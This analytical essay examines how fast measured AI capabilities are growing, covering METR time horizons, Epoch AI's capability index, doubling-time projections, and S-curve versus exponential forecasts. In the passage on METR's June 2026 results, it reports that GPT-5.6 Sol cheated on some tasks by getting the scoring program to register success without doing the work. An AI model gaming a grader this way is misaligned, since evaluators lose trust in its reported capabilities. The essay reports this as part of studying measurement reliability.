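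Some acceleration is therefore likely, but its date is uncertain by well over a year. The slope before the break also depends on old models with poor data. GPT-4's index score has an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, which is wider than a year's progress at the faster pace. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* urges caution with everything before 2023. On METR's time horizons, the same kind of fit put the break in October 2024, half a year later than on the index, with an acceleration of only 40%.

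The exact date of the break may not correspond to any event. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, five months after the supposed break. If they brought a sudden jump as well as a faster trend, a continuous line with one bend could not reproduce the jump, and the best fit would place the bend too early. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* gives this explanation some support. The best score among models without reasoning rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 135.8 in February 2025, roughly 10 points a year, which is closer to the old pace than the new.

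Recognizing the faster trend took much longer than two or three months. Kwa and colleagues at METR mentioned a possible acceleration in March 2025, eleven months after the April 2024 break. They had only six data points for the faster trend and kept the slower one as their main estimate, as *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post, points out. Ho and colleagues published their paper in late 2025, about a year and a half after the break. METR's revised horizons of January 2026 then showed clearly faster growth. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that METR's coding tasks might be responsible, since AI companies concentrate on coding, but cites the similar change in the ECI as some evidence against this.

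Ho and colleagues drew a straight line through the data available at the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They deliberately chose the worst moment for such a forecast, just before reasoning models appeared. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so a forecaster in September would have had little evidence of a lasting change.

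### Eight curves on four measures

By April 2026 there was enough data for a broader test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Three of the curves were made of straight lines: a single line, a line with at most one bend, and two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The other five curved upwards, ranging from a slight logarithmic acceleration through quadratic, power-law and exponential growth to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

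Adding parameters to a curve never worsens its best fit to past data, so the researchers judged the curves by their forecasts. They fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the procedure. They also checked whether removing single data points changed the ranking, and prepared the data in four ways, one of which guarded against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

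On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models forecast best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. But several of the upward curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test shows that progress sped up, not how it will continue. This two-line fit also depends partly on hindsight, because nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models in early 2024, when there were none.

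A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 data best, with no sign of acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not targeted such conditions. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models on the results, which is a plausible reason for the difference. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to reveal a change in pace reliably, so the straight line is weak evidence that progress on those tasks stayed at the old pace.

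### A second change, seen from inside

In spring 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which represented about six months of progress in two on the company's own version of the ECI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to tell whether the trend had changed. One result hardly moves a fitted line, and this one could have been a fluke or the product of an unusually large training run that the company could not keep repeating. He proposed waiting to see whether the next one or two major releases were also above the trend.

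In November 2026, after an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic, METR reported that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The interval excludes an unchanged pace, so METR detected the change about a year after it began. Anthropic had given METR scores for unreleased models, which outsiders did not have. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on the public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

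METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but that the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's reservations: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look like an acceleration. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

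Outsiders could have learned of the acceleration from Anthropic's earlier publications, but not of its full size. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration then under way. The system card (technical report) released with Claude Opus 5.5 later put the speedup at 1.5 or more, as thezvi notes, and the one for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not yet released, Infobae reports. A regulator without access to unreleased models therefore has to wait until they are released or someone discloses their scores, in addition to the time needed to detect a change in noisy data.

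## How fast are measured AI capabilities doubling, and how firm are the figures?

Anyone without access to unreleased models has to rely on public records, the best known of which is METR's series of time horizons. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows of the table come from that release, and the last row gives METR's figure after a correction in March.

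| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 h |

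From the first row to the last, the horizon doubled 7.7 times in just under three years, or about once every four and a half months. A line fitted through the leading models gives a faster or slower pace depending on where it starts and which tasks METR used:

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set | Growth per year, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
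| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days in their 2025 paper, and faster growth later that year lowered the estimate to 196 days. The enlarged set hardly affects the first row because METR reused its old estimates for pre-2023 models.

In the other two rows, the pace changed although the models were mostly the same. On the enlarged task set, GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which steepened the line between them. This change to the test shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty and considers the enlarged set an improvement overall.

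The starting date matters even more. The 89-day figure is based on the fewest models, has no published interval, and starts close to the break in trend that Epoch AI dates to 2024. The 131-day figure is better supported, but it averages a slower and a faster period.

### The March 2026 correction

Until March 2026, METR's curve-fitting software penalised steep success curves. Statisticians often use such a penalty, called regularization, to avoid fitting noise, but here it made every curve slightly too flat. The strongest models complete most of the tasks, so their curves fall to 50% only near the longest tasks, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR (2026) reports that removing the mistaken penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less.

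A 20% cut is a third of a doubling, or about a month of growth at the 89-day pace, and it barely changed the trend. According to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, METR's results file, with models up to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

### Why the newest readings are the least certain

To find the task length at which a strong model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. The enlarged set has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and none that take over 30 hours. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

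Because there are so few long tasks, results on short ones can move the estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR altered the data so that the model passed all of them, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The failures had flattened the fitted curve of success rate against task length. Without them, the curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

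METR also tried other reasonable analysis choices. Using different success curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Excluding METR's public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

The human completion times are another weak point. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Some tasks will look long only because the person who tried them was slow, so the longest times in the set are probably exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the size. With this correction and only the private tasks, the standard method gives a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. All these values lie inside the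 published interval, but most are below 12 hours.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with the warning about readings above 16 hours. METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives three possible horizons, none of which METR considers robust: 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The figure depends on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated by getting the scoring program to register a success without doing the task as intended. Counting these attempts as successes rather than failures raises the horizon. The lowest and highest figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of growth even at the 89-day pace.

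### Results since September 2026

Kinniment and colleagues published their update, with its longer tasks, on 20 November 2026. According to The Information's account of the results, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That doubling time of 110 days is equivalent to tenfold growth a year and lies between the two faster figures in METR's January table.

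Some press reports misstate the earlier doubling time, so it appears not to have changed. Newsroom America, for example, says METR's original chart showed a doubling time of four months, but that chart, from March 2025, showed seven.

The slow trend has not held up well as a forecast. Early in 2026, a METR researcher calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that it implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reached about twice that with months of the year left. The enlarged task set may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

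### When would the horizon reach a month of work?

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. To project when the horizon will reach that level, multiply the number of doublings still needed by the doubling time:

time needed = T · log₂(target / current value)

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in the January table, and 167 hours is 10,020 minutes. The ratio is 31.3, or 4.97 doublings. Counting from the model's release on 24 November 2025 gives these dates:

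| Doubling time | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 14 to 15 months | February 2027 |
| 131 days | 21 months | September 2027 |
| 207 days | 34 months | September 2028 |

The choice of doubling time moves the date by 19 months. Uncertainty in the starting value matters less, at least when growth is fast. At the 89-day pace, the two ends of Opus 4.5's interval give October 2026 and April 2027. The November results make the October date hard to defend, because GPT-6 Astra was still about two doublings short. Two more doublings from Astra's result of one working week, at 3.6 months each, lead to April 2027.

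In a note on the method's limits, a lead researcher at METR gives 2030 as the date implied by the original trend. The table shows 2028 for the same slow pace because Opus 4.5 was already well above that trend when the projection began.

All these dates assume a constant pace. *METR Time Horizons* projected that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers) made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. At Anthropic, METR's investigators found no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said they had no confidence in that conclusion, Infobae reports.

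Even with an accurate date for a one-month horizon, a company would not know when it could hand a month's work to AI. METR's researcher notes that most projects of that length require people to collaborate, while the tasks behind the trend are self-contained. It is also unclear whether a horizon of months or years would mean that a model matches a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who works entirely alone. The original tasks cannot distinguish the two because none involves a conversation with a human.

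### The UK's series on hacking

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. It first estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and later revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that two more models then exceeded the faster trend.

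At a doubling time of 8 months, task length grows 2.8-fold in a year, while at 4.7 months it grows 5.9-fold. A government department that relied on the first estimate would have prepared for half the capability it faced after a year, and for less than half if the two latest models reflect the true pace, though two models are not enough to show that. But the estimates have been revised towards faster doubling, as METR's have, and they measure tasks that bear directly on harm. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both organisations test models from the same few companies and METR's task set also includes cybersecurity tasks.

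### Are the tasks too artificial?

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the time horizons. Because a program must be able to score METR's tasks, they leave little room for judgement. They also involve no other people or AI agents, have mostly static settings, and rarely penalise a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues had rated the tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder, such as a changing environment. In their data, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, a result Witkin considers the more honest headline.

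He criticizes the human times even more harshly. METR found most of its testers through its employees' professional contacts and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. There were only about three successful attempts per task. When METR compared testers like these with its own engineers on problems from its own software, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. METR's intervals don't account for this problem because METR treats the human times as exact when calculating them.

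The usual reply is that such errors change the length of the measured horizons but not their doubling time. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, and a projected date would come 3.3 doublings later, or 14 months at the 131-day pace. Witkin answers that the error is unlikely to be constant, since expertise probably saves more time on long tasks than on short ones. In that case, the horizon has grown less than it seems.

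Overestimating how long the longest tasks take people makes the doubling time look too short, and the size of the error depends on the period measured. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If testers took ten times too long on the longest tasks and the right time on the shortest, the true span would be 10 doublings, and a doubling time of seven months would become a little over nine. Smaller errors matter over shorter periods. The time horizon doubled 6.5 times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. If METR had overestimated long tasks by a factor of two relative to short ones, the true figure would be 5.5 doublings, and the doubling time would rise from 131 days to 155. METR's researcher concedes that this kind of error could explain the apparent speed-up in 2025, because METR never timed people on most of the longer tasks.

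Witkin is right that the levels are unreliable and the intervals too narrow, but his conclusion goes too far. The measured horizon grew more than 3,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, and errors in timing people could not plausibly account for all of that growth. METR's check on the private tasks mostly resolves his other concern, that models have memorised published solutions, because the horizons of models other than Opus 4.6 changed by only 5% to 10% in either direction.

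The trend may still be weak evidence about other kinds of work. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. The November update also included tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

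OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures from actual work. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that its coding agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that task length at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

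Assuming typical task lengths of three and six hours, a rough calculation with METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of just under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled in about five months, close to METR's pace, but it is still many times shorter than the working week METR found for GPT-6 Astra. On the same two curves, the 80% horizon rises by only about a third, which would explain the slow growth Naam found in OpenAI's data at 80% success.

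Two success rates per month are very little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% point lies far outside the task lengths they cover. OpenAI's researchers may also have given their agents harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

### Is a 50% success rate good enough?

An employer would rarely hand over a task to a system that fails every second time. METR replies that its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so a stricter standard delays the date without changing the pace. According to its formula, the 80% horizon is

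h₈₀ = h₅₀ · (1/4)^(1/β)

where β is the steepness of the model's success curve. If β is the same for all models, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and the two must double together. If newer models have flatter curves, the 80% horizon falls behind.

There is some sign that the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is widening. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon in the 2025 paper, but for Opus 4.6 it is about ten times shorter, at a little over an hour. Part of the gap comes from failures on very easy tasks, which flatten the curve. The widening may be mostly noise, because METR found that using the same steepness for every model's curve predicts results on unseen tasks better than fitting a separate steepness for each model. In any case, the similar growth of the two horizons is weak confirmation of the trend, because both come from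 the same two-parameter curve.

Even an 80% success rate is too low for critical work, and METR cannot measure time horizons at much higher rates. A METR researcher estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

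Someone planning an attack may need much less than 80% reliability, since a failed attempt often has few consequences for them. Three independent attempts with a 50% chance each give an 88% chance of at least one success. Current models tend to fail the same tasks every time, so repeated attempts help less than this. Still, someone concerned with misuse has more reason to watch the 50% horizon than someone deciding what to automate.

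### Exponential in which unit?

The same progress is roughly linear on the ECI. Epoch AI finds growth of 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI finds 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At five points per doubling of the time horizon, these rates imply doubling times of 130 and 111 days. That is almost exactly what METR found, but the conversion is approximate and is itself based on METR's horizons.

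The two formulas have the same shape, but METR's uses the logarithm of the horizon where the ECI's uses capability. The exponential curve appears only when METR converts that logarithm back into hours. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves used the logarithm, so its "exponential" curve was doubly exponential in hours.

Critics conclude that the exponential growth comes from measuring ability in time, not from AI itself. A slightly harder problem can take a person many times longer, so a model that improves by equal steps in difficulty will show exponential growth in task length. Treating hours as the measure of ability also has the odd consequence that Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance over Opus 4.5 than all earlier AI progress combined, because the time horizon rose by more than six hours in the three months between them.

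This is a good argument against reading the horizon as a measure of intelligence, but ECI points are no closer to being one. Their spacing depends on the S-shaped function that Epoch AI assumes for every benchmark, and another function could stretch or compress parts of the scale. Changing the unit could even turn a straight trend into a curve, so anyone who claims that progress has accelerated also needs to name the unit.

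Hours are the right unit for some purposes. If the damage an AI system could do grows with the amount of skilled work it can replace, doubling the hours matters even when each doubling is an equal step in difficulty. But if the danger comes from one ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network, the date when models acquire that ability matters more than the shape of the curve, and that date is the same whether the chart shows hours, logarithms or index points.

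## Can exponential growth be told from an S-curve before it bends?

A projected date for a one-month time horizon depends on the horizon continuing to double. If AI capability is instead following an S-curve, the measurements so far come from its lower part, and the horizon will level off, perhaps well below a month. The formula for the logistic curve shows why the two are so hard to tell apart before growth slows.

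Dividing the S-curve, y(t) = K / (1 + 2^(−(t − t₀)/T)), by the exponential that it resembles early on, E(t) = K · 2^((t − t₀)/T), gives

y(t) / E(t) = 1 / (1 + 2^((t − t₀)/T)) = 1 − y(t)/K

The S-curve is therefore below its early exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. It is 10% lower than the exponential at 10% of the ceiling and 50% lower at half the ceiling. On a logarithmic chart, the gap is −log₂(1 − y/K) doublings. In the table, T is the initial doubling time.

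| Share of ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Time left until the inflection point | Current doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 doublings | 6.6 T | 1.01 T |
| 10% | 0.15 doublings | 3.2 T | 1.11 T |
| 20% | 0.32 doublings | 2 T | 1.25 T |
| 30% | 0.51 doublings | 1.2 T | 1.43 T |
| 50% | 1 doubling | 0 | 2 T |

If the typical measurement error is half a doubling, the gap between the exponential and the S-curve only becomes as large as that error near 30% of the ceiling, about 1.2 initial doubling times before the inflection point. For a capability that starts out doubling every four months, that is about five months' notice of the inflection point, with 1.7 doublings left before the ceiling.

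A single reading half a doubling below the forecast would not be surprising, so the analyst needs several. Suppose there is a release every two months and she uses the running sum described earlier, this time to add up how far readings fall short of the forecast. With a threshold of 4, the alarm typically comes two months after the inflection point, when the quantity has reached 59% of its ceiling. With a threshold of 2, it typically comes two months before the inflection point, but false alarms are much more common. Both timings assume that she knows the early slope exactly. If she estimates it from readings that have already begun to fall below the exponential trend, the fitted line will be too shallow and will hide part of the shortfall.

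Early readings also contain almost no information about how high the ceiling is. When the exponential has reached 10, an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 is at 9.9 and one with a ceiling of 100 is at 9.1. Readings that are typically off by a factor of 1.4 are too noisy to tell the three curves apart.

### Fits made before the halfway point

Debecker and Modis measured this uncertainty in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), using some 35,000 fits to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least the first half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives the confidence as 95%. METR's time horizons are far less precise than the rule requires, since half a doubling of noise means errors of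 around 40%.

S-curves fitted to earlier data also tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis, who reported fitting at least 15,000 S-curves to real data, warns that fitting programs place the ceiling as early and as low as possible, and that noise makes this worse. To compensate, he fits each series several times with different weights and keeps the highest reasonable ceiling. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later.

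Growth can remain exponential even after the curve visibly bends. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) fits a model of infection and lockdown to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020. In the model, people enter confinement at one rate and leave it at another. Infections peak and then fall if enough people stay confined; otherwise, growth slows to a second exponential with a longer doubling time. With the paper's median estimates for Spain, the doubling time lengthens from under two days to about a month, and the start of that bend looks much like the approach to a peak.

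The model matched the past well, but it gave only a 26% chance that the measures then in force would produce a peak. The peak came around 18 April. The government had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, and this may have helped, so the peak does not make the forecast wrong. More importantly, when Castro and colleagues repeated the fit on a simulated epidemic with no noise and no missing cases, the growing phase was still compatible with a wide range of futures. Adding more data did not always narrow the range. A slowdown in AI progress could be just as ambiguous, since it might lead to a ceiling or only to a longer doubling time.

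### A sigmoid fitted to METR's horizons

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued doubling. Kwa and colleagues had considered a sigmoid, or S-curve, and reported that its inflection point was far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper. Only three of the 15 models came out after that date.

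The fit minimised squared errors in the raw length of the horizon, which gives most of the weight to the newest models. A 20% miss on GPT-5's 137 minutes is an error of 27 minutes, or about 750 when squared. A 20% miss on GPT-4's 4 minutes is an error of 0.8 minutes, or 0.64 when squared, so the same percentage error counts more than a thousand times as much for GPT-5. The curve could be completely wrong about every model before 2023 and the total error would barely rise, so a handful of models from 2024 and 2025 determine its shape. Measured in hours, their horizons rose roughly in a straight line, which is also what the middle of a sigmoid looks like. On a logarithmic scale, a 20% error counts the same for every model, so the long run of earlier doublings also shapes the fit.

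The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues concede that this comparison is unfair to the exponential, because it measures error in raw hours and METR fitted its curve to logarithms. They also tested the curves on the data used to fit them, which they acknowledge. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. The version for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position*, has a firmer subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", but makes the same claims and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

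The sigmoid failed as a forecast almost at once. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, METR put its horizon at 137 minutes and that of o3, released in April, at 92 minutes. Interpolating between the two gives about 110 minutes in early June, at the fit's inflection point. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at that point, so the fit implies a ceiling of just under four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the fit, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on METR's enlarged task set. METR gives this as 11% more than on the old set, which means the horizon was about 4 hours 50 minutes on the tasks used for the fit.

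Opus 4.5's interval is so wide that this result alone proves little. FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), a think-tank blog post, argues that the models OpenAI and Anthropic released on the day the paper appeared refuted it. Releasing a model doesn't measure its horizon, but METR's later figures also count against the paper. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% on the enlarged task set, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage puts it at about six hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, although the lower end of its interval, 5 hours, would still fit under that ceiling. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is more than six times the ceiling, and no reasonable correction for the change of tasks would account for that difference.

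These results refute one curve and its date, but they do not show that growth will continue. An exponential fitted to the same 15 models would also have been too low.

### S-curves in a chain

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which is more interesting than the single sigmoid because it gives a reason for growth to slow. It splits a model's horizon into two parts:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

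Here d is the release date, b is the capability of the base model, which comes mostly from more data and larger models, and r is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models that do not reason. Both b and r are sigmoids, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base capability was levelling off just as reasoning became the main source of growth, so the two together looked like a single exponential.

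The two-part model stays close to METR's original trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. The original trend was too low for 2026, so the two-part model was too. METR's November update found the horizon still doubling every 3.6 months, with no sign of flattening, though only a few months had passed since the supposed inflection point.

The researchers support the idea with a theorem about k technologies whose contributions multiply. Each is a sigmoid, and the inflection points are evenly spaced, a distance α apart:

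f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Before the first inflection point, f grows like e^(kx). After the last one it is close to its ceiling. In between, for α of at least 2, it is roughly

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²)

The slope of this product's logarithm is its growth rate, k − x/α, which falls by one each time a technology passes its inflection point. With four technologies, the rate goes from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and 0. On a logarithmic chart, the product therefore bends downwards from the first inflection point, but METR's horizons and the ECI both became steeper after 2024. A fixed set of technologies that were all growing from the beginning cannot explain this steepening. A new technology has to start growing later, as reasoning does in the two-part model.

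Performance can grow exponentially even if each technology levels off, as long as new ones keep arriving. Suppose each technology raises performance tenfold over two years and then stops improving, and a successor is always ready. Performance then doubles about every seven months. If one successor is late, growth stops until it arrives, and no one could have predicted the delay from the earlier performance data.

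*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay by Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes the airspeed record as the product of three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Each generation improved until it reached its limits, and then the next replaced it. The last one stopped at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a better one.

Modis argues that a logistic forecast assumes the kinds of events in the historical data will continue. If competitors launched powerful new products throughout the period, the forecast already accounts for further launches, so they are no reason to reject it. New training methods have arrived repeatedly since 2019, so by the same reasoning METR's trend already includes them. Ge and colleagues interpret METR's study in much this way, as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming, and object that nothing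 guarantees they will. The disagreement is about whether new methods will keep arriving, and a curve fitted to past horizons provides little evidence about that.

### "As long again"

Alexander wrote his essay partly as a reply to the sigmoid paper. He ranks its forecast first among failed predictions of a levelling-off, ahead of official forecasts for solar power and birth rates. He argues that every exponential must end, but not necessarily when someone analyses it. In his view, the best way to predict the end is to understand the process. For anyone who doesn't, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will continue for about as long as it already has. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, so he expects the trend to last about seven more years, with a 22% chance that it ends in less than two.

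The rule follows from one assumption, that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. If it has lasted a years so far, then

P(it lasts at least r more years) = a / (a + r)

With a = 7 and r = 2, this is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves Alexander's 22%. The chance is one half when r equals a, so "as long again" is the median. The average is infinite because the formula gives very long trends a lot of weight. The 95% interval runs from a/39 to 39a, which for AI means from two months to 273 years. This range reflects how little we know, but it is too wide to base many plans on.

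The result also depends heavily on when the trend is assumed to have begun. Alexander himself says to count from the last change of shape. Epoch AI dates a change of pace to April 2024, and METR found another at Anthropic, starting around October 2025. The next table applies the formula to all three start dates, as of May 2026.

| Trend counted from | Age | Median time remaining | Chance of ending within two years |
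|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 years | 7 years | 22% |
| April 2024 | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 49% |
| October 2025 | 7 months | 7 months | 77% |

The "end" of a trend here means any change in it, including an acceleration. Both changes in the table were accelerations, so someone who expected the 2019 pace to change would have been right but might still have been unprepared for faster growth.

The random-moment assumption is also doubtful, because people start to argue about a trend when it is large enough to worry them, not at a random time. Exponential growth also uses up its inputs faster and faster, so predicting that it will last as long again is a much stronger claim than it sounds. METR's horizon grew from two seconds to 12 hours in seven years, a factor of 21,600. Seven more years at the same average pace would multiply it by 21,600 again, to about 130 years of full-time work. That may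 be possible, but it would require far more computing power, or far better methods, than the first seven years did.

Alexander has a stronger case when he asks people who expect an early plateau to name its cause. His rule is most useful as a check on forecasters who think a trend must stop soon because it has already gone so far, but it doesn't support any particular date.

### Growth that bends upwards

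The same data could also belong to a curve that will become steeper, and an upward bend is about as hard to see early as a downward one. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the quantity will be about half a doubling ahead of a steady exponential after four doublings. If the first doubling takes four months, all four take about 14 months.

In 2025, an online analysis claimed that METR's horizons fit a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date, better than an exponential. Its author had fitted the hyperbola to raw hours and the exponential to logarithms, then compared the errors in raw hours, which favored the hyperbola. When a critic fitted both curves to raw hours, the exponential's squared error was about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also did better when both were fitted to logarithms, and the author accepted the correction. Epoch AI avoided this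 problem in its comparison of eight curves by fitting all of them to the same values.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines what might cause such growth. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so progress may depend on the capability already reached. In the usual model, capability A grows by k · A^r per unit of time. Growth is exponential if r = 1 and hyperbolic if r is any larger. Other formulas give growth in between. If A grows by k · A · log(A) per unit of time, its doubling time keeps shrinking but A stays finite on every date. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is also superexponential, and it also stays finite.

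These equations assume that each improvement feeds back at once. In practice, an AI system has to help design, train and test the next one, and Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some fixed length, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability cannot become infinite by then, however large the gains. It could do so only if the rounds shrank towards zero quickly enough, for example by taking two years, one year, six months and so on, so that infinitely many fit into four years. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink like this, because training runs and chip production take time.

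Ord finds it more plausible that an acceleration would pass through several stages. Growth begins as an exponential at the pace of human research, speeds up as automation shortens each round of research, settles into a faster exponential when the rounds can't get much shorter, and finally levels off. An analyst who fitted a hyperbola during the second stage would predict growth to infinity, but the next stage would be exponential growth with a shorter doubling time. He concludes that without strong assumptions about the type of curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

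The time horizon is a special case because it could become infinite without anything impossible happening. Ord compares it to the average time between failures of a machine. A system that never failed at the kind of task METR uses, however long the task, would have an infinite horizon, but it might still be poor at work those tasks don't test. A hyperbola could therefore describe the horizon correctly and still be misleading about AI capability in general.

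### What knowledge of causes can settle

Curve-fitting is worst at estimating the ceiling, and sometimes there is another way to find it. Rearranging the formula for the early exponential gives the date of the inflection point:

t₀ = t + T · log₂(K / E(t))

Getting K wrong by a factor of two moves that date by only one doubling time, so even a rough estimate is very useful. If 1,000 people in a town of 100,000 have caught a disease and the total doubles every week, the inflection point is at most about seven weeks away, because the town will run out of people to infect. A health official can work this out while the data still look exponential.

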